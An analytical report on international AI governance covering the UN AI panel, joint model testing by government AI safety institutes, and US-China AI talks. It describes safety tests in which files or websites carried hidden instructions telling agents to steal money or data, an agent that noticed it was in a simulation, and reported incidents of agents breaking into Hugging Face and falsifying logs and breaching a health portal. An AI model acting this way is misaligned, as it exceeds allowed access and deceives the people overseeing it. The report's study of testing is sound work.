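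Under a rule of unanimity, a controversial sentence is less likely to survive when more governments have to agree to it. Suppose each government has a 1% chance of finding a particular sentence unacceptable, independently of the others. Among 29 governments, the chance that nobody objects is 0.99²⁹, or about 75%. Among 195, it is 0.99¹⁹⁵, or about 14%. Many more sentences survive in practice, because governments with similar interests object to the same ones and most objections end in a change of wording. But the calculation helps explain why a declaration backed by 87 countries might be blander than one backed by 28.

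The best-known example of damage comes from Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the summary of a report on cutting emissions. Some fast-growing countries objected to figures that sorted countries' emissions by national income, and the governments dropped those figures. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, protested in an open letter. He wrote that governments had deleted almost 75% of the text in his part of the summary because they would approve nothing that any one of them found uncomfortable. He thought delegations were protecting their positions in the climate negotiations. The deleted material stayed in the full chapters, which far fewer officials would read.

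Berlin was not typical. *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with approved texts across several reports. It found that government review and approval usually lengthened the summaries, by 17% to 53%, and that the text shrank mainly where a subject was very sensitive and governments could not agree. In the one summary that the paper followed through every stage, the summary's writers made most of the changes before the final meeting, in response to governments' written comments, and these changes mainly improved clarity and rigour. So governments' comments improved much of the text, while their veto did harm in a few places, which unfortunately tended to be those where countries had to decide who should do what.

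In return for this control, governments gave up some of their freedom to dispute the findings later. In 2018 they approved the summary of an IPCC report, which found that limiting global warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around the middle of the century. At the UN climate conference in 2021, nearly 200 governments put the same figures into their joint decision. A delegation that wanted to dispute them would have had to explain why its own government had approved them three years earlier.

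But governments did not always accept the reports they had approved. When the 1.5°C report came out, the American government said that letting the summary pass did not mean endorsing its findings. Two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped a climate conference from "welcoming" the report, which an earlier conference had requested. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the IPCC. Helping to edit a text seems to make an undecided or mildly reluctant government more likely to stand by it, but has much less effect on one that has decided to reject the whole subject.

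Line-by-line approval is also slow. The IPCC takes five to eight years to complete a full round of reports, partly because they go through several stages of review. Bengio's team published a second full edition a year after the first, with two shorter updates in between because a year was too long to wait. Under the IPCC's rules, the United States could have blocked the summary of the 2026 edition by itself, but under the rules that applied, it could only decline to be associated with it.

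### The United Nations' scientific panel

The UN has recently tried an arrangement that lies between these two. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments and others called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year the panel must summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, without telling governments what to do. It may not consider military uses, so it can't study some of the dangers that most worry the rival powers, such as AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

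More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied through an open call in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a list of 40 names to the General Assembly. Under the resolution, he had to look for expertise first but also for a balance of regions and sexes, and to give "due consideration" to government nominees. No country or employer could have more than two members, and candidates had to declare financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The final list had 19 women and 21 men.

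The General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, so the Trump administration let it pass. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a formal vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and roughly 70 member states did not vote.

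The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and urged the organisation to keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. In remarks quoted by the Inquirer, the delegate also complained that the selection had not been transparent, and said that the United States would not hand authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The concern about authority seems misplaced, since the panel cannot make rules, set standards or enforce anything. A better argument would be that a scientific body can still shape what governments regard as normal, and that rules may follow.

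Ukraine supported the panel but not the expert nominated by Russia, who its delegate said had close links to Russian institutions, including a part in running a large state-owned bank. The private dialogues on AI safety have the same problem with participants who depend on a state, and a promise to serve in a personal capacity doesn't remove it. But one member with such ties has limited influence on a panel of 40. Britain asked the members to agree on rules for handling evidence and disagreements, and to publish those rules. China wanted the panel to treat help for countries with little AI capacity as a core issue.

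Governments thus chose the panel's members but had no further control over the text. UN staff organise meetings and help with the work but do not direct it, and neither they nor the member states approve the findings. In March 2026 the panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, four months later. Its central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel adds that governments need evidence to act on, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. According to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, the panel also found that systems become harder to monitor and control as they act more independently, and it called for more independent testing and common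 standards. Safety is only one of the report's topics, alongside economics, human rights, culture, education and the environment. The panel has promised a fuller report in 2027.

The UN's press release (United Nations, 2026) describes this as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Bengio's other report, on AI safety, had already gone through two full editions by then, although it covers less ground and only about 30 countries had nominated people to advise on it. The difficulty of acting before the evidence is clear was already a theme of the safety report in 2025. Bengio leads that report, helps to lead the UN assessment and convened the private dialogues, so a government that meets the same warning in all three places has not heard it from three independent sources.

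The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). That is far more countries than have endorsed any AI summit declaration. Governments that had not taken part in the Bletchley or Seoul summits could respond to the preliminary report's findings, but officials had only five days after it appeared to read it, consult their ministries and prepare a position.

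### Independence and ownership

Governments do not have to approve the text of Bengio's safety report, as they do with the IPCC's summaries. Its writers could therefore describe the possibility of losing control of AI in February 2026, when a draft containing those words would have had little chance of being approved by 87 governments in New Delhi. They could also ignore the American withdrawal. But the report is easy to set aside, because ministers don't have to respond to a text they haven't approved. The drafters of two declarations in a row left it out, and no government had to explain why.

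Governments might not have used the report even if they had edited it. France and India wanted summits about growth, and might have given an approved summary only a polite mention. Governments included the 2018 climate figures in a joint decision because they were already negotiating about emissions and needed a number. They are not negotiating limits on AI in any comparable forum, so an approved finding on AI would have no negotiation to help settle. If such talks began, an agreed account of the risks would be much more useful, and the case for letting governments approve a short summary would be stronger. At present, though, requiring unanimous approval would give a veto to the United States, which opposes the whole exercise.

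The UN's resolution provides for another way to involve governments, which leaves the scientists' report unchanged. The two co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue, which meets in New York in May 2027, are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into a wider UN review of digital cooperation. Governments would negotiate a separate text that they could hardly disown afterwards, but they don't have to base it on the scientists' findings. The panel's members can write what they like about AI, but they know that the governments they report to may decide, as part of the same review in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue on their present terms.

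## Joint testing by government AI safety institutes

Government AI safety institutes do some research themselves, by testing advanced models and trying to improve the tests, whereas the UN panel and Bengio's team summarise other people's research. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes at the Bletchley Park summit. The British one had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

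### What an institute can obtain

Academics usually have to wait until a developer releases a model to test it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines five African projects that measured what models can do. None documented access to the inner workings of a proprietary model, or to any model before its release, so their results came too late to affect release decisions.

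Some developers voluntarily give institutes earlier access. In 2024 Anthropic let the American and British institutes test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The institutes examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and found that known ways to bypass its safeguards usually worked.

Institute staff with security clearances can also use classified knowledge of threats. A tester who knows which steps in making a weapon stop most amateurs can ask a model better questions than one who has read only the published literature. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) describes institutes as well suited to such tests because they combine technical skill with connections to government. But it suggests sharing the testing methods only among countries that already share intelligence, and it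 warns that companies may be less willing to submit their models for testing if an institute passes the results to many other governments.

### The pilot test

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a mission statement published by Canada's industry department (ISED), lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The United States was the network's first chair.

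Three members, the American, British and Singaporean institutes, had already tried testing a model together in October and November 2024. They used Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had published for anyone to download. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the aim was to learn how to test together, not to discover anything new about Llama. All three institutes used two standard tests that the best models had nearly mastered. One had school mathematics problems, and the other had reading questions, some of which the text did not answer.

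| Institute | Maths, % correct | Reading, F1 score | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, without examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, asking for step-by-step reasoning |

Singapore's first maths score was 6.5 points below the American one. The scores should have been almost identical, because all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams shared their code, read through the model's answers together and traced the gap to the limit on answer length and the way the software picked the final answer out of the text. Either can cause the software to mark a correct solution wrong.

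The gap in reading scores had a different cause. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the words in the model's answer that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answer that the model gives:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the right answer is "in 1957" and the model outputs "in July 1957", its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its score is 0.8. Better instructions can therefore raise the score by making the model's answers match the expected wording more closely, even if its reading comprehension is no better. The American team had spent extra time improving its instructions, and scored more than nine points higher than the British team. The American result was closer to the best the model could do and the British result was closer to what a casual user might get, so neither was wrong. The institutes discussed writing down their methods before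 future tests and agreeing on how to report negative results.

The Americans also tested Llama in 14 languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But they had given it examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, which may explain part of the gap. Members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests.

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

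*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's second exercise, in February 2025, which drew on the members' native speakers. The institutes tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore's institute ran every test. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones on their own systems, to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

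A third AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people who knew the language then checked its judgments. According to the human reviewers, one model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. In every language, the models scored within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English results. Safeguards against trickery were the weakest.

The human and AI judges disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, a model began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In one case, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human judge thought the detail encouraged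 the user to go ahead.

People could also disagree about what counted as harm. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test for infringement of the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The team advised the network to consider national law and culture when choosing future prompts. During the exercise, the institutes added a "not applicable" label for responses that fitted neither verdict, such as gibberish.

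### Testing agents

The third exercise tested AI agents, which are harder to judge than chatbots because a tester has to follow a series of actions instead of reading one reply. The network published the results for its meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of personal information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

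For the fraud and leakage tests, the institutes gave two agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal money or data. One agent behaved safely in about 46% of cases and the other in about 23%. In the earlier language exercise, the best results for some kinds of harm were close to 99%, although the models and tasks were different.

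Small differences between languages mean little here, because the institutes ran each combination of agent and language only once. If each task is treated as an independent trial with a pass rate p of 0.46, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/156) ≈ 0.08

or about eight percentage points either way. The apparent slight advantage of English could therefore be chance.

Based on lessons from the language exercise, the institutes used two AI judges instead of one and kept the AI verdicts on a separate sheet so that they would not influence the human judges. But the AI and human judges disagreed even more often than before. Depending on the language, one AI judge differed from the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges classified one task as harmless even though it told the agent to move money from stolen accounts. The human judges also struggled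 with some decisions, such as whether an agent should send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

The organisers found that their instructions to the AI judges listed only ways to fail, so the judges could mark a successful outcome as a failure. They rewrote the instructions to define success as well. Some agents recognised that they were in a simulation. One invented personal data on request while urging responsible use of "such simulations", so it might have behaved differently with real tools.

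In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two other models 40 difficult puzzles and 79 easier ones, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions, removing a tool, or doubling the amount of text a model could process before it had to stop made no significant difference. Making the answers more random worsened one model's results and left the other's largely unaffected. UK AISI's official summary, *International joint testing exercise*, attributes the decline to Model F, while Seah and colleagues consistently attribute it to Model E. The summary probably swapped the labels, but outsiders can't check because the institutes haven't named the models.

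### What the tests needed from governments

None of the three exercises required classified information or an unreleased model. The tasks came mostly from public collections, and at least six of the models that the institutes tested or used as judges were available to download. A group of universities with enough money and native speakers could have done much of the work. Government involvement mattered mainly because the people who test models for governments learned from the mistakes. The institutes changed their methods from one exercise to the next, though their reports don't show that any developer changed a model as a result.

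The countries had unequal roles. According to the 2026 study by Adan and colleagues, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own tools. Canada also has no documented role in running models, so national wealth does not fully explain the division of work. The records don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role.

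The division matters because the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had the most knowledge of Kiswahili but did not control the scoring, and India, which announced its own institute in January 2025, is not in the network. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and be free to publish. Those terms would matter even more to a rival country, which would have little reason to trust a score it could not reproduce.

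### China's counterpart

China is the most important country outside the network. Its counterpart to the network's institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, debuted at the Paris summit in February 2025. Singer and colleagues trace it to a small group of well-connected experts who wanted a Chinese body that could deal with the new foreign institutes. Its public figures include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Fu Ying announced it to foreign audiences. In 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become the national institute, and the association brought existing organisations together so that the government did not have to choose between them.

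The association's ties to the state are close but hard to define. Fu said that it was "established with government support", without naming a department. Its members include state-backed laboratories and two research bodies under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The latter has little experience of AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to coordinate the other members or to represent industrial development interests. The association's telephone number and address are at Tsinghua University.

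As of June 2025, the association did not test models itself. Singer and colleagues point out that a body focused on foreign engagement could give Beijing a voice abroad without imposing safety requirements on Chinese developers. The association's name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

The British institute has its own testers, whereas the Chinese association would have to borrow testers from its members. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) all evaluate models, but Singer and colleagues found the quality of their evaluations sometimes unclear.

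### Admitting China to technical work

The best reason to admit China is that its developers build models close to the frontier. If Chinese and foreign testers used comparable methods, each side could better understand the other's warnings. Chinese testers could also improve the network's testing, which has twice covered Mandarin without a member from mainland China. In the agent exercise, both AI judges were stricter than the human judges in Mandarin but more lenient in most other languages. People who test Chinese models every day might be able to explain why.

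The main objection is that methods for bringing out a model's full ability could leak. Even in the pilot, the teams discussed how the American instructions had raised the reading score, and a similar exchange about hacking could help a rival. American law may also hinder joint testing, because the US government has put BAAI on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. If Chinese officials wanted political content to count towards a safety score, the other members would probably refuse.

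In a 2024 commentary, Adan and colleagues propose a compromise in which countries with established institutes would be core members, with votes and full access to shared material. Particular Chinese scientists, university centres or technical organisations could join as associates or observers and work on selected projects. Adan and colleagues consider it low-risk to share definitions of an AI incident, evaluation software and lists of what to test for. Core members could keep classified methods and sensitive results to themselves.

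The pilot could serve as a template for a first project between the institutes and a Chinese laboratory. They could choose a downloadable model and a public set of questions about fraud, then agree in advance on the instructions, answer length and scoring rules. Each team would run the test on its own computers before exchanging scores and the model's answers. Fixing the instructions would keep the teams from revealing their best techniques. But the teams would learn little about the most dangerous abilities, which testers can find only by trying hard to bring them out. They would still learn whether they could get the same result, and any disagreements would be about code and scoring, the kind that the pilot teams managed to settle.

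Some members have already worked with Chinese organisations outside the network, which doesn't require all ten members to agree. Singer and colleagues report that Singapore worked with BAAI on adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and that the British institute has approached Chinese organisations.

### Paying for research abroad

The British institute also funds outside research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for work on making AI systems behave as people intend. The fund began with about £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. Its first partners included the Canadian institute, Amazon's cloud computing business, Anthropic and the American charity Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in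 eight countries.

A government institute was therefore distributing money from companies whose models it also tests. This is a conflict of interest, though it would be worse if the companies chose the projects. The British institute runs the selection, with advice from outside scientists including Bengio, and OpenAI has said that its contribution does not influence the choice. Researchers can also do this work without seeing an unreleased model or a classified document, so a government can fund it abroad more easily than it can share its tests. But grants run out, and Adan and colleagues found in a 2026 study that all 12 of the African projects they examined relied on temporary resources. They argue that independent testing needs permanent staff, computers and several years of funding.

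State funding can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the research. The United States committed $11 million to the network's work, according to Singer and colleagues, but $3.8 million was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration largely dismantled. The Alignment Project depends less on any single election because several governments, companies and charities fund it.

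### New names and fewer tests

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute's first director resigned soon after Trump took office, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept many of its main functions. In December the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name.

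Both the network's name and its purpose had narrowed. At its launch, members had said they wanted to understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce harm. A year later, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* stressed better measurement, public trust and wider adoption of AI. It also announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The United States remained a member.

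American participation in the joint tests is harder to follow. The United States helped to lead the pilot, but the language report does not list it as a participant. The 2026 study by Adan and colleagues counts it in the second exercise, which also had a cybersecurity part. The United States took no part in the agent exercise, but the teams that ran the hacking tests used the American centre's software for the 40 harder puzzles.

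The members continued to exchange methods after the renaming. They met in San Diego in December 2025 and agreed on several principles, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Under these principles, evaluators should state their purpose before they begin, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, and give the uncertainty of their results. The members did not agree on how much to disclose when a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. The Canadian institute later argued for as much openness as possible, except about things like test questions on weapons and hacking, or new ways around a model's safeguards.

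UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports on another meeting in Seoul, held alongside a machine-learning conference, and still lists all ten members. By then the members had finished their first joint guide for outside evaluators. It builds on US government guidance and covers the kinds of problems the pilot exposed, such as inconsistent settings and scoring. They plan to write more, especially about agents. But Adan and colleagues reported in November 2026 that they had found no joint test published since the agent exercise of July 2025. The members may have run others in private, since a test that used classified knowledge or an unreleased model would be hard to publish.

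## Official talks between the United States and China

China does not belong to the network of government testing institutes, so its officials need another way to discuss AI safety with the American government. The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in May 2024 and their second in September 2026. Private dialogues helped prepare for the talks, but only officials can make promises about their armed forces or order companies to report accidents. So far the talks have produced a few sentences about human control of weapons and a plan for a channel the two sides could use to warn each other about AI incidents.

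### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks in November 2023, and their governments met in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political officials, and the two sides had different aims. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), the Chinese delegation wanted Washington to reverse its tightening of limits on technology exports, and proposed joint research and development projects. The Americans saw the talks as a way to make conflict less likely, and were unwilling to relax the controls or develop the technology with China. The meeting ended without a decision or a joint statement, although both governments said they were satisfied with the exchange.

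It is unclear why no second round followed. Three weeks after the Geneva talks, Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said the United States was interested in continuing. But China had less reason to return because the United States would not give it something it had asked for, and the Biden administration had only eight months left in office.

Biden and Xi did agree on one point that November, that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, credits the Geneva meeting with this agreement. If that is right, the meeting achieved more than it seemed to at the time. But the agreement was much narrower than the American declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 governments had supported and China had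 declined to sign.

The nuclear statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. An AI system could still analyse radar signals and alert a president to incoming missiles without breaching the statement, as long as the president gave the order. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He wants Washington and Beijing to agree on red lines and detailed procedures for assessing risks, and to bring in Britain, France and Russia.

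### From Beijing to Washington

Official contact on AI resumed with Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no agenda. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks.

Chinese experts writing around the time of the visit wanted a wider agenda. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and recommended narrow subjects such as testing methods, terminology and ways to report incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanging methods for evaluating models, but warned that China would not accept rules the United States had written alone. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to China's Ministry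 of State Security, cited the International AI Safety Report in an essay and warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. None of these writers spoke for the government, but their essays suggest that Beijing could have discussed much more than terrorists and criminals.

Bessent's timetable slipped by at least two months. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round of AI talks took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the AI talks, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. They also lead their countries' tariff negotiations.

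This arrangement gives AI a regular place on an agenda that both governments take seriously, because Bessent and He talk often and have access to their presidents. But MacCarthy and Schonander had instead recommended a technical exchange that left out export controls. In a call to Bessent on 6 November, He protested about recent American economic restrictions. Xinhua's summary of the call does not mention AI. If talks on AI are not held separately, a trade dispute can displace or end them.

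The presidents met again in Washington for a three-day summit. When it ended on 26 September, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* finds the two governments' announcements similar in substance. However, the White House said the leaders had agreed to speak of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling the talks the China–US AI Dialogue.

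The difference does no harm if everyone treats the terms as synonyms. But many researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and no such system caused the accidents of 2026. A written definition of an incident would have to make clear that it covers ordinary AI agents too.

The governments also count the rounds differently. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American administration described the talks planned for November as the first, although China's commerce ministry had already announced a first round in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House had promised a meeting "by November".

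In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems. An exchange on testing could be the most useful of these for safety researchers, but Bessent did not say how much detail the United States would share.

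### Shenzhen and the missing text

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power, and they hugged briefly. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

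The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Voice of America is the US government's international broadcaster, so it had no obvious reason to play down an American success.

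Chinese accounts of the meeting are vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry used similar language and named no limits on military systems. Xi's words fit Bessent's version, but they would also fit a conversation about civilian systems that escape their developers' control.

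| Meeting in 2026 | What both governments announced | What rests on one side's word |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | An official dialogue on AI | Bessent: the talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents and a further exchange by or in November | White House: the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence". China's commerce ministry: a first round had already taken place |
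| Shenzhen, November | No shared text on military AI | Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions |

Bessent described the agreement in two ways in the same interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, the operation would satisfy the second version, because a person launched it, but not the first. Even the first version does not specify whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve the whole attack in advance.

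TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao, who studies China at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its opponents. He worries that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A rule that only requires a human to be present would not prevent this, because an officer with ten seconds to decide may approve whatever the machine recommends.

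The presidents could have put something in writing. In November they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement that covered nuclear risk reduction, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but it has weaker official backing. Both presidents made the 2024 promise, and their governments coordinated its announcement. A future Chinese government could deny that the Shenzhen understanding ever existed.

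At the same APEC summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and people had to be careful with it. Although an incident channel is consistent with this position because it doesn't restrict what companies build, his remarks leave little prospect of an international body that could inspect models or set common limits during his term. But China's foreign ministry still wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, and its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described the dialogue with Washington as part of a wider effort.

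### How an incident channel would have to work

By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Several specialists told VOA what the channel would need.

Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says both countries would first need a system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government can't warn a rival about an accident it hasn't heard of. The United States has only part of such a system. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* (2026) reports that they agreed to form internal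 teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These controls should stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. They may also help a company notice an accident, but the commitments Mediafax lists do not include a duty to report it to the government.

The two governments then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo expects one type of reportable incident to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects officials to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

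Two incidents from 2026 show how much this choice matters. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The table applies both triggers to these incidents and to two invented ones.

| Incident | Trigger: unauthorised access in either country | Trigger: serious physical or economic harm |
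|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Notice, if purely American cases count | Probably no notice |
| An agent breaches the Australian portal | No notice, because the victim is in a third country | Depends on what happened to the data |
| An American agent reads files at a Chinese university (invented) | Notice | No notice |
| An American agent shuts down a Chinese hospital (invented) | Notice | Notice |

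With a low reporting threshold, each government would send many notices and reveal more about the weaknesses of its companies' systems. A high threshold would protect those secrets, but early, harmless incidents that warn of worse ones might go unreported. The Australian case also shows that a channel between only two countries could leave out a government that needs the warning more urgently than Beijing does. Other borderline cases involve no agent. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

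Triolo thinks that reporting an incident that crosses the threshold would require dedicated technical staff, either at existing safety institutions or at new regulators. They would have to tell the other side which system was involved, whether it was still running and how to block it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, could do this for the United States. The choice is less obvious in China, where the association that represents the country abroad relies on its members for technical staff.

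Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, argues that the most serious cases, such as incidents that affect nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, should quickly reach both leaders. She separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and what a notice can achieve depends on which kind of incident it reports. Both governments want to catch a criminal who uses AI to attack a bank, but if one government is attacking the other, it may use the channel to lie.

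The receiving government therefore has to judge whether to believe a notice. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in the computers of their power grid and at first see a 30% chance that it is a deliberate attack. Suppose also that Washington would send a notice in 90% of accidents, and would send a false one in 30% of attacks. After a notice, the chance of an attack is

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.13

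so the message has reduced the danger of retaliation by mistake. But if no notice arrives, the chance becomes

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.75

and an accident now looks like an attack. These numbers are invented, but they show that a channel can make silence more alarming than it was before.

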